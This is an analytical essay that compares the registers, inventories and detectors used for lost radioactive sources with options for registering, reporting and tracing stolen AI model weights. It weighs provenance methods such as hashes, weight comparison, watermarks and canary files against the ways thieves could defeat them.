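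But the penalty also has to be likely. Someone who opens a strong radioactive source will probably be in hospital within weeks, where staff will ask what they have been handling, but someone who secretly keeps leaked weights on a home computer gives the police no reason to look. If the chance of conviction is one in a thousand, a penalty that the offender considers as bad as losing $100,000 deters only those who value the model at less than $100. That would persuade many casual downloaders to delete it, but hardly anyone who had a serious use for it.

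## Can a register show what is missing?

In all four accidents, the authorities learned that a source was out of control only after it had made people ill. A register can give an earlier warning, because somebody can compare the list with the sources present. American regulators had no national list of individual sources until 2009, and they built one after an official review found large gaps in what they knew.

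### What American regulators knew in 2003

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2003) found that no federal or state agency tracked individual sources. Regulators tracked about 20,000 licensees and the maximum quantity of material each could hold, so a hospital's licence did not show whether it had all the sources it was allowed or none. The NRC based its estimate of 2 million sources on licence counts and a survey from the early 1990s. Licensees had to keep their own records, and inspectors checked them. State regulators oversaw nearly 80 per cent of licensees and kept separate databases that the NRC could not access.

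Buyers of some weaker devices, such as fixed gauges and luminous exit signs, received a "general licence" without applying, and the NRC learned their names from manufacturers' sales reports. The NRC estimated that about 40,000 owners had 600,000 of these devices. In April 2001 it began mailing registration forms to about 2,800 owners of the riskier ones. Two years later, 61 per cent had replied, 11 per cent had not, and 28 per cent of the forms had come back as undeliverable. The NRC hired a private investigation firm to help find the missing owners. These were mostly ordinary businesses that had bought a device openly from a manufacturer that reported the sale, whereas a government trying to register the holders of a leaked model would have no names to start from.

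Between 1998 and 2002, American holders reported more than 1,300 cases of lost, stolen or abandoned sources, about 250 a year. They recovered most of the sources. The total also includes sources with known locations, because oil companies sometimes abandon a source stuck down a well, fill the well with concrete and put up a warning marker.

In one of the cases, a North Carolina hospital carried out its quarterly inventory in March 1998 and found 19 caesium sources missing, 18 of them from a locked safe. Together they held about 0.022 TBq, more than half the amount that later contaminated the research building in Washington State. Investigators searched from the air and on the ground but never found the sources or worked out what had happened. Because of the inventory, though, the hospital knew which sources were missing, probably within about three months of their disappearance and before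 anyone was known to be hurt.

### How the National Source Tracking System works

In May 2003 a government working group recommended a "cradle to grave" record of every high-risk source. Congress required one in 2005, and a rule from the NRC (2006) set out how it would work. Licensees began reporting to the National Source Tracking System in January 2009.

The system covers sealed sources in Categories 1 and 2. A cobalt source for a cancer clinic would go through it as follows.

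1. The manufacturer gives the source a unique serial number and reports its model, material, activity and date of manufacture.
2. When the manufacturer ships the source, it reports the clinic's licence number, the shipping date and the expected arrival date.
3. The clinic files its own report when the source arrives. If that report never comes, the regulator has a reason to ask where the source is.
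4. A company that takes the source apart reports that too.
5. Whoever disposes of it reports the date, the method and the number of the waste container.

Each report is due by the end of the next business day, according to the NRC. Licensees must also check the register against their stock once a year. Oregon's *OAR 333-125-0001* sets this check for January, and licensees must resolve any discrepancies and confirm by the 31st that the data are correct.

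A source leaves the active list when someone destroys, disposes of, exports, loses or steals it, or when it decays below the threshold. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Source Tracking System* describes removal for export, loss or theft as reversible. If the police find a stolen source, the NRC can look up who had it last and make the entry active again.

The system is small and cheap. The NRC and the states oversee about 80,000 Category 1 and 2 quantities of material. About 977 licensees report to the system, according to NRC figures, and they file roughly 17,800 reports a year. The system costs the government about $3.4 million a year to run and licensees about $0.7 million, or around $50 per source in total. The NRC also added 97 optional data fields for licensees' benefit, but no licensee has ever used them. They remain because removing them would cost money.

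The register is better at showing who is responsible for a source than where it is at a given moment. Licensees do not have to report moving a source between their own authorised sites or, in most cases, to temporary work sites. A radiography camera can therefore spend the week in a van while the register lists it at the company's storeroom. This gap matters because most of the thefts in the IAEA's records happen in transit.

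A yearly count can also leave a theft undiscovered for months. If a licensee counts its sources every T days and a theft is equally likely on any day, the theft goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, or about six months with a yearly count. Other rules therefore require holders of Category 1 material to detect an unauthorised removal immediately, and holders of Category 2 material to check every week that it is still there. A weekly check reduces the average delay to three and a half days.

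In April 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposed dropping the weekly check. The check was meant to limit how long an insider's theft could go unnoticed, but the NRC argued that people who use a radiography camera every day would notice its absence anyway. This is true of cameras in daily use, but not of a disused source in a back room, which companies are more likely to forget. Under the proposal, holders would still have a general duty to monitor their sources and detect their removal.

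### Sources below the threshold

The 80,000 quantities are about 4 per cent of the 2 million sources in the 2003 estimate. The rest are weaker, but a Category 3 industrial gauge can still cause permanent injury. Holders must report losing many of these weaker sources, even though the national system does not track them. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 16, 2025* (2025) describes devices below Category 3 that went missing at a facility in Illinois. The manager found two in October and two more in December, each identified by its serial number, while a fifth was still missing. The facility's own records served as the register, which works as long as the facility stays in business and keeps good records.

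Canada's national register includes weaker sources than the American one. The country's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, counted 202,838 sources in 2025, of which 99,448 were in Category 3, the largest category. The American cutoff would exclude more than half of the total. Canadian inspectors also compare the register's entries with the sources on licensees' premises, and they checked compliance with the tracking rules in 72 inspections that year.

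The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has repeatedly shown how a buyer can exploit the American threshold. In 2007 its investigators obtained a genuine NRC licence for a company that existed only on paper, altered it to remove the limit on quantity, and got two suppliers to agree to ship devices. In a later test, published in 2016, officials turned down two of three fake companies after visiting them but licensed the third. In 2022 GAO reported that its investigators had forged licences and used them to buy Category 3 material from two vendors. The vendors shipped the material, and GAO refused delivery and had it returned safely.

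Two purchases can add up to a higher category because the categories depend on quantity. A Category 3 source can have up to ten times the D value, so two sources with six times the D value each total twelve times, which is a Category 2 quantity. Neither purchase would appear in the tracking system. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Protection and Security of Radiation Sources* describes linked databases that let a seller verify a buyer's licence before a transfer. But sellers had to verify licences this way only for Categories 1 and 2. For weaker sources, they could rely on a copy of the licence, which is easy to fake.

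The European Union's threshold for a "high-activity" source is roughly the D value, a tenth of the American tracking threshold. Directive 2013/59/Euratom, which member states had to apply from February 2018, requires each national regulator to record these sources and their holders and to update the record after transfers. Before receiving a source, the holder also has to show that there will be money to deal with it at the end of its life, even if the holder goes bankrupt. That would have covered the American clinic with a single cancer-treatment machine. The EU has no single register, so a source that crosses a border moves from one national list to another. A lower threshold would not stop a forger, but it would give the regulator a transfer report with a licence number to check, which GAO's vendors did not have to send.

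### The IAEA incident database

No worldwide register of radioactive sources exists. The IAEA instead keeps a list of incidents called the Incident and Trafficking Database, which it set up in 1995. *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (Physics Today, 2026) breaks down the database's 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 by motive.

| Link to trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
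|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Not enough information | 1,120 | 24% |
| Unlikely or ruled out | 3,147 | 68% |

The 359 incidents include scams in which somebody offers harmless material for sale as radioactive, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*. But some of the 1,120 unexplained incidents may have been trafficking.

News coverage of these numbers contains a mistake. Nuclear Engineering International reported that stolen material was never recovered in more than 59 per cent of transport thefts, "about 400 incidents". But 400 is roughly the total number of transport thefts, since almost 55 per cent of the database's 730 thefts and attempted thefts happened in transit. 59 per cent of that total is roughly 240. One version of the Nuclear News article also gives the figure as 400, while another says only that the material was still missing "in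 many cases". An older count suggests a lower non-recovery rate for thefts of all kinds. IAEA Bulletin's *Nuclear Security* (2020) reported more than 250 thefts of sources in the previous ten years, with about a third of the sources unrecovered.

Four hundred transport thefts in 33 years is about 12 a year. Nuclear News gives an IAEA estimate of 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material a year. On those figures, there is about one reported theft for every 1.6 million shipments, so the risk to any one package is very small.

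Because reporting is voluntary, the database undercounts thefts. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. Some of the rest may have had nothing to report, but others may have been embarrassed by a loss, slow to report it or unaware that anything was missing. Changes in reporting also distort the trend. Reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025 because states sent in older cases, and a jump in 2006 and 2007 came from one state's change in reporting practice.

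An older survey gives some idea of how large the undercount could be. In 2003, GAO asked other countries about their losses. The 49 that replied had about 7.8 million sources and had recorded 612 as lost or stolen since 1995, or roughly 77 a year. The United States, with 2 million sources, was recording about 250 a year, which is about 13 times as many per source. American companies may be somewhat more careless, and the United States may count smaller devices, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. GAO also found that many countries did not systematically account for their sources, and a country with poor records can look safe because it does not notice its losses.

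The IAEA (2025) says that reporting a loss makes recovery more likely, since other countries can look out for the material. Only participating states and a few international organisations can see the reports, which probably makes governments more willing to send them. A shared database of AI thefts could work the same way. Developers would be more likely to report a break-in to a confidential database than to a public one, and other developers could check whether the same intruder had broken into their systems.

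### What a register of weights could record

A government could adapt much of the American tracking system to model weights. It could require developers to register their most dangerous models, name every organisation and site that holds a copy, and report each transfer by the end of the next business day. The recipient would file a matching report. Each model's entry would need an identifier similar to a serial number. The obvious candidate is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. A common type has 64 characters however large the file is. Changing a single parameter produces a completely different hash.

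All exact copies of a model have the same hash, so a hash identifies the model but not the particular copy. A developer could send each recipient a slightly different file, so that the hash of a leaked copy would show who had received it. But rounding or fine-tuning the weights would change the hash, so a leaked copy would match the register only if nobody had altered it.

The register would also need to define a copy. A company that serves a model to millions of people loads the weights onto new servers all the time, and reporting each one would be absurd. The American system avoids a similar problem by ignoring movements under a single licence. A weights register could do the same and record only which organisations hold the model and at which sites. A closed model might then need a few dozen entries, far fewer than the number of sources the NRC tracks.

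A list of the sites holding a model's weights would be useful even before a leak. A regulator who saw forty sites on it could ask why the developer needed so many. If the developer went bankrupt, the court would know where to find the weights. After a leak, investigators would know which organisations to question first. The list would also help thieves, so access would have to be restricted. The NRC treats its register of radioactive sources as sensitive and does not let people look up the sources in their home town.

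### Why a stock count cannot find a stolen copy

The yearly check works for radioactive sources because of a simple sum:

missing = opening stock + arrivals − recorded departures − current count.

The North Carolina hospital should have had 19 sources in storage and had no record of any arriving or leaving. A count found none, so all 19 were missing.

Now suppose a developer has registered 40 copies of its weights, and an intruder copies one of them over the network. The developer has recorded no arrivals or departures, and its next count finds 40 copies. The difference between the recorded and counted totals is zero, as it would be without the theft. Counting weekly or even hourly would not reveal the theft, because the original copy is still in place.

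Auditors can still find an extra copy by counting. If an auditor searches a contractor's servers and finds a 41st file that is not on the list, somebody has broken the rules, perhaps only through laziness, and the developer can delete the file before anyone steals it. But auditors can search only the places they have access to, which excludes a thief's computer.

A developer that wants to know whether anyone has taken its weights has to watch the file while it is being copied, because no later inventory will reveal a copy it missed. It can log every time someone opens the file, measure how much data leaves the servers and investigate unusual transfers. These records are useful only if the monitoring was on and covered the right systems, and a skilled intruder may be able to delete them. The public learned of Mistral's leaked model because someone uploaded it to Hugging Face, which a thief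 who wanted to use it quietly would not have done.

### Duties to report a theft

American licensees must report a missing source even if it has hurt no one. They must report strong sources immediately, while the Illinois facility had 30 days to report its much weaker devices. The main laws on reporting the theft of model weights differ on whether a theft must cause harm before it has to be reported.

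| Rule | When theft of weights must be reported | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | When it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | When it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
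| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | When it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for a first report | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, who report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the clause on theft does not apply unless someone is injured, so it does not require a report in the period before any injury, when a warning would help most. Even after an injury, the developer may never be able to show that the stolen copy caused it, because a victim such as a hospital cannot tell which model an attacker used.

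New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule, which made theft of a frontier model's weights a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Later amendments brought the act close to California's wording but kept a shorter deadline. The change made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it removed a reporting trigger that was better for the public.

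The EU's code is closer to the rules on radioactive sources, because it names the exfiltration of weights (copying them out of the developer's systems) as an example of a serious breach. After the first report, the developer sends updates until it has dealt with the incident. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Following the code is one way to show that they comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. A company that has not signed the code can meet its duties in another way, so it is less clear that it would have to report a theft that had harmed nobody.

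*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill before Congress that would require large developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence, including the model's weights and records of its activity. The bill covers models built with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Penalties could reach $2 million a day. The bill's main purpose is to let the government order a developer to shut down a dangerous model, which would have no effect on a copy that had already been stolen.

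All these duties depend on the developer noticing the theft and being willing to admit it. An inspector may catch a hospital concealing a missing source by counting its stock, but no such count would expose a stolen copy of the weights, so a developer worried about its reputation may say nothing or avoid looking too hard for thefts. Regulators could reduce that temptation by inspecting access logs instead. They could require developers to record every access to the weights, keep the records for several years on a system that people with access to the weights cannot alter, and let inspectors test whether an unauthorised transfer would set off an alarm.

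## Can a lost source or a leaked model be detected?

Access logs and registers help only if the owner keeps them properly. A radiation detector responds to any source within range, so it can find one that nobody has reported missing. Its range is limited because the dose rate falls with the square of the distance, as it did around the cylinders in Georgia. Shielding reduces the dose rate further, by a factor of roughly 2^(x/h), where x is the thickness of the shielding and h is the thickness that halves the radiation. For caesium-137, h is about 6.5 millimetres of lead.

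### The capsule in Western Australia

In January 2023 a caesium-137 capsule 8 millimetres long fell out of an industrial gauge somewhere on the 1,400-kilometre road journey from a Rio Tinto iron ore mine to Perth. Its activity was about 19 gigabecquerels (0.019 TBq), or about a fifth of the D value for caesium-137. That put it in Category 4, so the American tracking system would not have covered a source this weak.

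Australia's federal radiation agency worked out how strongly such a capsule would show up. ARPANSA's *Missing Source Dose Assessment* (2023) uses a dose rate of 8.216 × 10⁻⁵ millisieverts (mSv) an hour at one metre for each megabecquerel. For 19 GBq, or 19,000 megabecquerels, this gives

19,000 × 8.216 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.56 mSv an hour.

The agency's own figure was 1.64 because it rounded the activity up to 20 GBq. For comparison, ARPANSA's *What is background radiation* puts the average natural dose in Australia at 1.7 mSv a year, or about 0.00019 mSv an hour.

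| Distance from the bare capsule | Dose rate (mSv an hour) | Multiple of natural background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1.56 | About 8,000 |
| 10 metres | 0.0156 | About 80 |
| 90 metres | 0.00019 | About 1 |

These figures ignore absorption by the air, which matters little at 10 metres but noticeably reduces the dose rate at 90.

The state regulator's fact sheet, *Information for community members regarding safety of missing radiological capsule* (Radiological Council, 2023), gives the same dose rate. It lists a dose of 0.26 mSv for ten minutes at one metre, which is 1.56 mSv an hour. It compares this dose to 10 days of natural background radiation, but at a background rate of 1.7 mSv a year, the dose equals about 56 days.

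Nobody noticed the loss for about two weeks. According to ARPS Conference's *Missing Radioactive Source Incident in WA* (2023), the gauge left the mine on 10 January and reached Perth on the 16th, but workers found the capsule missing only when they unpacked the gauge on the 25th. The authorities warned the public two days later.

ANSTO's *Radioactive capsule goes missing in Australian outback* describes how the country's nuclear research organisation adapted a radiation camera to work from a moving vehicle. Its staff first drove past a similar source in Sydney to check that the camera could detect it at different speeds and distances. On 1 February, a team driving south of the town of Newman at 70 kilometres an hour saw a spike at 662 kiloelectronvolts, the energy of the gamma rays used to identify caesium-137. The capsule was two metres from the edge of the road. An investigation later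 ended without charges or fines, according to Brissenden's *No charges or fines for WA's wayward radioactive pill*.

At that speed a vehicle could cover the whole route in about 20 hours, so searching for an object smaller than a coin was feasible. It helped that the capsule was lying in the open. ARPANSA calculated that the dose rate at a vehicle 15 metres away would be 7.3 microsieverts an hour (a microsievert is a thousandth of a millisievert). Half a metre of concrete, which the agency used as a rough substitute for soil and road, would cut this to 0.013 microsieverts an hour, about a fifteenth of natural background. If a grader had buried the capsule under the verge, the same team could have driven past without detecting it.

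The searchers also knew what they were looking for and which road it was on. Nobody would have sent a convoy into the desert if the gauge in Perth had not shown that something was missing.

### Searching a city

Officials in Goiânia had less information in 1987, because people had carried an unknown number of caesium fragments around a large city. According to IAEA's *Radiation sources*, they began searching on foot and identified seven main areas of contamination around the junkyards. In some places the dose rate reached one sievert an hour at one metre.

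A helicopter then surveyed more than 67 square kilometres in two days and found only one site that the ground teams had missed. The dose rate there was about 20 mSv an hour at one metre, more than ten times that of the Australian capsule. The helicopter could still have missed weaker spots, especially near the junkyards, where strong radiation could mask them. Officials therefore used car-mounted detectors to survey more than 2,000 kilometres of streets, about 80 per cent of the city's road network. These detectors could find contamination only if it was close enough to a road.

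The three methods made up for one another's weaknesses. People on foot can find a weak source but take a long time to cover a city, while a helicopter is fast but has to fly at a distance from the ground. All of these surveys started after the medical physicist had confirmed caesium in the city. For the nearly two years that the source sat in its machine at the abandoned clinic, nobody had a reason to fly over it, and the shielding would have blocked most of its radiation anyway.

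### The wrong turn at Los Alamos

Permanent detectors can detect a lost source even when nobody suspects a loss. The best-known discovery of this kind happened by accident on 16 January 1984, when a lorry carrying steel reinforcing bars took a wrong turn near the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico and passed a roadside radiation monitor. The monitor triggered a camera, and officials used the photograph to trace the lorry to a steel company in Albuquerque.

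NRC's *Contaminated Mexican Steel Incident* traces the radiation to a cancer-treatment machine in Ciudad Juárez, across the border from El Paso, Texas. A clinic had imported the machine in 1977 and stored it without a Mexican licence. In late 1983 a clinic electrician and others took it apart and loaded it onto a pickup truck, and somebody broke open the capsule. The capsule held about 6,000 cobalt-60 pellets, each a millimetre long, with a total activity of about 15 TBq. The parts reached a scrapyard on 6 December, and foundries began melting the contaminated scrap four days later.

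Cobalt is magnetic, so pellets stuck to the scrapyard's lifting magnet and travelled with the steel. The pellets fell off lorries along the roads, though they did not crumble like the caesium in Goiânia. Mexican teams found 62 on the ground, and aircraft later located at least 21 more radioactive spots in Juárez and along the road to Chihuahua. Other pellets had stayed in the pickup, which stood in a residential street until 26 January, and children played on it.

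For more than five weeks, contaminated steel passed through the foundries and over the border without setting off an alarm. One foundry made reinforcing bars, and another made iron bases for restaurant tables. The table company's computer list showed 33,000 castings shipped to 1,400 customers, and inspectors found about 2,500 of them radioactive. An Illinois state trooper whose patrol car carried a radiation detector stopped one truckload on a toll road.

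Builders had already used some of the bars. The NRC estimated that about 31 tons remained in structures in Arizona and Nevada and, with little confidence, that about five more tons were unaccounted for. Much more of the steel had stayed in Mexico. Time's *Aftermath of a Nuclear Spill* put the amount at 3,500 tons and reported that investigators had so far found 30 to 40 houses built with it.

If the driver had followed the right road, no one would have discovered the contamination until another detector picked it up or someone fell ill. The table company began checking all its incoming scrap after the accident, and the NRC supplied better instruments to border crossings.

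### Why the Acerinox mill melted a source

Many scrap dealers and steelworks now have detectors at their gates, but a detector can miss a source that is still inside its shield. Ten centimetres of lead would reduce the radiation from the Australian capsule by a factor of about 43,000, which would bring the dose rate below natural background even at one metre. A thinner shield can have the same effect if the source is in the middle of a lorryload of steel.

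That apparently happened in southern Spain. On 30 May 1998, the Acerinox stainless steel mill near Cádiz melted a caesium-137 source that had arrived by sea in a load of scrap, probably from the United States. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the scrap was believed to have been screened while the source was still in its shielding. Caesium boils well below the melting point of steel, so in the furnace it escaped the shielding and left with the fumes, whereas the cobalt in Juárez had mostly stayed in the metal.

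The mill detected contamination in its smoke filters on 2 June but did not inform Spain's nuclear regulator until the 9th, and the public heard on the 12th. Bloch von Blottnitz (1998), a member of the European Parliament, set out these dates in a formal question to the European Commission, *Radioactive gas emission from the Acerinox factory, Cadiz, Spain*. Meanwhile the caesium had drifted across Europe. Papastefanou cites readings of up to 2,000 microbecquerels per cubic metre of air in the south of France around 2 June. At that level, one caesium atom decays in each cubic metre about every eight minutes, which is harmless but measurable.

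Spain's monitoring network did not pick up the release. E. Gil of the Spanish regulator explains in *The Spanish System for the Radiological Surveillance and Control of Scrap*, a paper for an IAEA conference, that the network was sensitive enough to protect people's health but not to detect an event like this one. Spain began adding a smaller number of much more sensitive stations. By then the mill had also sent contaminated dust to other plants, which needed cleaning too.

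In November 1999 the government, the steel and scrap industries and the national radioactive waste company signed a voluntary agreement. Companies that joined would check all metal entering their plants and inspect the finished products. If an alarm sounded, they would hold the shipment, isolate the source and tell the regulator. The waste company would take the source away under a permission the ministry had granted in advance, so a scrap dealer would not need a licence to hand it over.

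The agreement also settled who would pay. If the source came from within Spain, a national waste fund covered the cost. If it came from abroad, the company paid but could try to recover the money from its supplier. This gave companies less reason to pass a troublesome object on to somebody else, as the junkyard owner in Samut Prakan did. Foreign suppliers had to certify that they had checked their scrap. CSN's *Radiological surveillance of metallic materials and Megaport* reports that Spain extended the system to its main ports in 2010.

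Sources have still got through. In June 2023 the Megasa steelworks in northern Spain melted a caesium source, and staff learned of it when a lorry carrying furnace dust set off the detector on its way out, according to Kallanish's *Radioactive alert halts Spanish Megasa Narón plant*. The exit detector stopped the dust from reaching another plant, although it was too late to protect the furnace. Checking loads on the way out as well as on the way in is useful because melting removes the shielding that can hide a source from the first check.

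### Radioactive shrimp from Cikande

In 2025, frozen shrimp shipped to the United States were the first sign that an industrial area in Indonesia was contaminated. American customs officers detected caesium-137 in shipping containers at four ports, and in August the US Food and Drug Administration warned consumers about the brand of shrimp. One sample contained about 68 becquerels per kilogram, far below the agency's intervention level of 1,200.

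Indonesian investigators traced the caesium to Cikande, an industrial area west of Jakarta, and blamed a steelworks there that had melted contaminated scrap. They found contamination at 22 production facilities, including the shrimp plant.

The detectors at American ports mainly exist to find smuggled nuclear material. They found the caesium even though nobody there was looking for shrimp or knew about the steelworks. This is a great advantage of radiation detection: one instrument can find a source from any country, in any product, without a description of what is missing. But the detectors found the caesium only after it had spread through a working industrial estate, and no alarm would have sounded in Los Angeles if the factory had sold only to local customers.

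Radiation detectors also raise alarms for things that are not lost sources. In June 2026 a waste site in New York State held a rubbish lorry after an alarm, and county officials said that nuclear medicine patients can leave detectable waste (Gillis 2026, *Port Chester sanitation truck detained after radiation detected, officials say*). Lorries carrying such waste may wait for days or weeks until the radiation decays.

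A load of scrap may pass several detectors between the yard and the furnace, and each one raises the chance that a source is found. With three independent detectors that each find 70 per cent of sources, the chance that at least one finds it is about 97 per cent. In practice it is lower, because a thick shield can hide a source from all three. If the source never passes a detector, the chance is zero, however good the detectors are. The Goiânia source passed none while it was in its clinic, and a leaked model on a private computer is usually out of reach of any detector too.

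### Recognising a copy of a model

A stored file emits nothing that would identify it from outside. Running a large model uses electricity and produces heat, but so does rendering a film on the same hardware. Investigators can recognise a leaked model only by examining the file, querying the model or studying its output.

Comparing file hashes is the check that takes the least computation. A model hub can check the hash of every upload against a list of leaked files almost instantly, even if the file has been renamed. A match is excellent evidence that two files are the same. But editing the weights or saving them in another format changes the hash, so ordinary users would defeat the check without intending to, and the lack of a match is almost no evidence that an upload isn't a leaked model.

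Comparing the weights works much better. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they were trained on the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model's weights still strongly resemble the original's. Researchers call such a lasting trait a fingerprint.

The difficulty is to show that a resemblance is not a coincidence. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), used the fact that many of a network's internal units can change places without altering its behaviour. Their test measures how closely the units of two models correspond, then compares this with the result after shuffling one model's units at random. If the models are unrelated, the original order should match no better than a shuffled one. With N shuffles, of which b match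 at least as well as the original, the probability of so close a match by chance is

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1).

If none of 999 shuffles does as well, p is 0.001. The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair, including pairs with models that other people had heavily fine-tuned.

Someone who knows about this test can evade it by shuffling the model's units before publishing it. The researchers therefore built a second test that first matches corresponding units. It still identified models after such tricks and after individual layers were retrained, and it could identify which parts of a smaller model came from a larger one. Unlike the first test, it does not give exact probabilities, though it performed well in their experiments.

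Merged and distilled models are harder to trace. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on model ancestry has mostly assumed a single parent, so it does not deal properly with models made by averaging several others. Distilled models are harder still, because the new model learns from the old one's answers and may share none of its weights. Comparing the weights would then correctly show no relation, even though the abilities had been copied.

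### Tests that use only a model's answers

Often an investigator cannot see a model's file but can send it questions and try to work out its origin from the answers. People did this informally in 2024 when they guessed where the "miqu" model came from. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena turned the idea into a statistical test. They gave two models the same prompts, counted how often the models agreed and checked whether they agreed more often than unrelated models would.

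Across more than 600 models, the test identified 80 to 90 per cent of the derived ones, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were in fact derived. These are good results for a method that needs no access to the weights. But the largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models whose theft would cause the most alarm.

The share of correct accusations would also be much lower on a hub where leaked models are rare. Suppose people upload 5,000 models in a day and five derive from a leaked one. A test that catches 85 per cent of the copies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would find about four copies and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 13 would be correct. The hub could then run a weight comparison on the flagged files, much as a scrapyard worker searches a lorry with a hand-held detector after the gate alarm sounds.

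A newer test uses the order in which a model saw its training data. Models tend to remember recent examples slightly better than earlier ones. If a suspect model remembers examples better the later they appeared in a developer's secret, random training order, that match would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned models in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong match arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less.

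This method suits a leak because the developer only has to shuffle its training data and record the order in advance. It does require access to the probabilities the suspect model assigns to particular pieces of text, which many commercial services do not show. The six weaker results also suggest that the method can miss some fine-tuned models.

### Watermarks and files that report back

A developer can instead mark the model before anyone steals it. Some watermarks adjust the choice of words as the model writes, but a person with the weights can run the model without this step. Casper and colleagues describe more durable watermarks in the weights themselves, either a faint pattern of added numbers or an unusual response to a secret prompt. If each partner's copy had a different mark, the developer could identify whose copy had leaked even after somebody had edited the file, which is not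 possible with a hash.

Existing watermarks are not dependable enough to identify leaked models. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which rounding, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing parts of the network) made marks undetectable. Some marks resist particular attempts at removal but fail against distillation or a combination of changes, and there is no standard test for realistic combinations. The 2026 review also found no mention of provenance methods in the developers' technical reports it examined. Some developers may use such methods without saying so, perhaps to avoid prompting thieves to look for the marks.

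A developer can also make a model file send a signal when somebody loads it. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* explains how to do this with Pickle, a common format that can contain program code as well as data. The developer adds a few lines of code that make the computer look up a unique internet address, and the lookup alerts the security team. The model otherwise works normally.

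Nvidia's main suggestion is to leave a decoy model where authorised staff have no reason to open it. An alert then suggests that an intruder is inside the company's storage, and there may still be time to protect the real weights. The method is weak for tracking a stolen model. Safer formats such as safetensors, which Nvidia itself recommends, do not run code and so cannot trigger the alert. A thief can convert the file to one of these formats or load it on a computer with no internet connection, and no alert will arrive.

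| Method | What the investigator needs | After fine-tuning | After merging | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The suspect file and the known hash | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weight comparison | Both sets of weights | Usually works | Uncertain | Fails if no weights were reused |
| Comparison of answers | Access to the suspect model | Often works | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Watermark in the weights | A mark added before the leak | May fail | May fail | May fail |
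| Signal on loading | A file that runs code, and an internet connection | Fails if the file is saved without the code | Fails if the file is saved without the code | Fails |

### Hubs as scrapyards

A model hub resembles a scrapyard or a port because copies from many places pass through it. It also has the files, so it can use the weight comparisons that work best. Casper and colleagues warn that mapping the ancestry of every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving each day. Looking for one leaked model is far easier because the hub needs to compare each upload only with that model. Casper and colleagues say that comparing two particular models takes little computation.

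A port detector needs no sample of the missing source, but a weight comparison needs a copy of the leaked model's original weights. Sending copies to every hub would create more places from which they could leak. For public uploads, the developer could avoid this by downloading suspicious models and testing them itself. For models that can only be queried, the developer could give investigators a list of prompts and the expected answers.

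A developer that does not know its model was stolen may never start looking for it. It would therefore be sensible for developers to continuously check public uploads against their most dangerous models, just as steel mills check every lorry without waiting for a report of a missing source. This should cost little compared with training, and it might be how a developer first learns of the theft.

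Model hubs have less reason than steel mills to cooperate. A mill that melts a radioactive source may have to stop production and pay millions for cleaning, so it has a reason to buy a detector before any law requires one. A hub that hosts a leaked model may gain visitors. Spain's voluntary agreement fit the industry's interests, but an agreement with hubs would probably have to be backed by a legal duty to check for leaked models. It could still copy Spain's approach to reporting, with a single contact and protection for a hub that promptly removes the file.

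The hub also removes only its own copy of a leaked model. Everyone who downloaded the model before its removal still has it, whereas a source stopped at a Spanish mill's gate cannot go anywhere else. The hub's download records might help investigators find some of these users, if they had real names on their accounts.

### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies are the other obvious place to look, and MacCarthy's case for a ban relies on them for models too large for most people's own machines. A cloud company knows who rents its chips and for how long, but usually not which model a customer runs on them. The customer may encrypt the files, and some chips also encrypt data while processing it so that the cloud company cannot read it.

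A government could require customers who rent large amounts of computing power to say which models they use, with occasional checks on their answers. This would catch careless companies and some people who didn't know a model's origin. A criminal could give a false name for the model, and the cloud company would have to put test questions to the model to discover this. General scanning of customers' private files would be much more intrusive than a radiation detector, which reveals little about a lorry's contents beyond the presence of radioactive material.

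No one appears to have measured how much open-weight model use passes through hubs and cloud companies and how much takes place on private hardware. Casper and colleagues say that the spread and use of these models are hard to track. They report more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face for one OpenAI open-weight model, but downloads don't equal users, because an automated system may download the same file hundreds of times and one person may copy a single download to a whole office.

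Even a reliable share for published models would be a poor guide to leaked ones. People use hubs for published models because hubs are convenient and lawful. If a leaked model were illegal and hubs checked for it, the people with the most to hide would switch to direct file sharing and their own machines. Scavengers rarely avoid radiation detectors, because they don't know they have a source. A smuggler who does know can use a thick shield, but it is heavy and may look suspicious, whereas keeping a file off a hub takes no effort.

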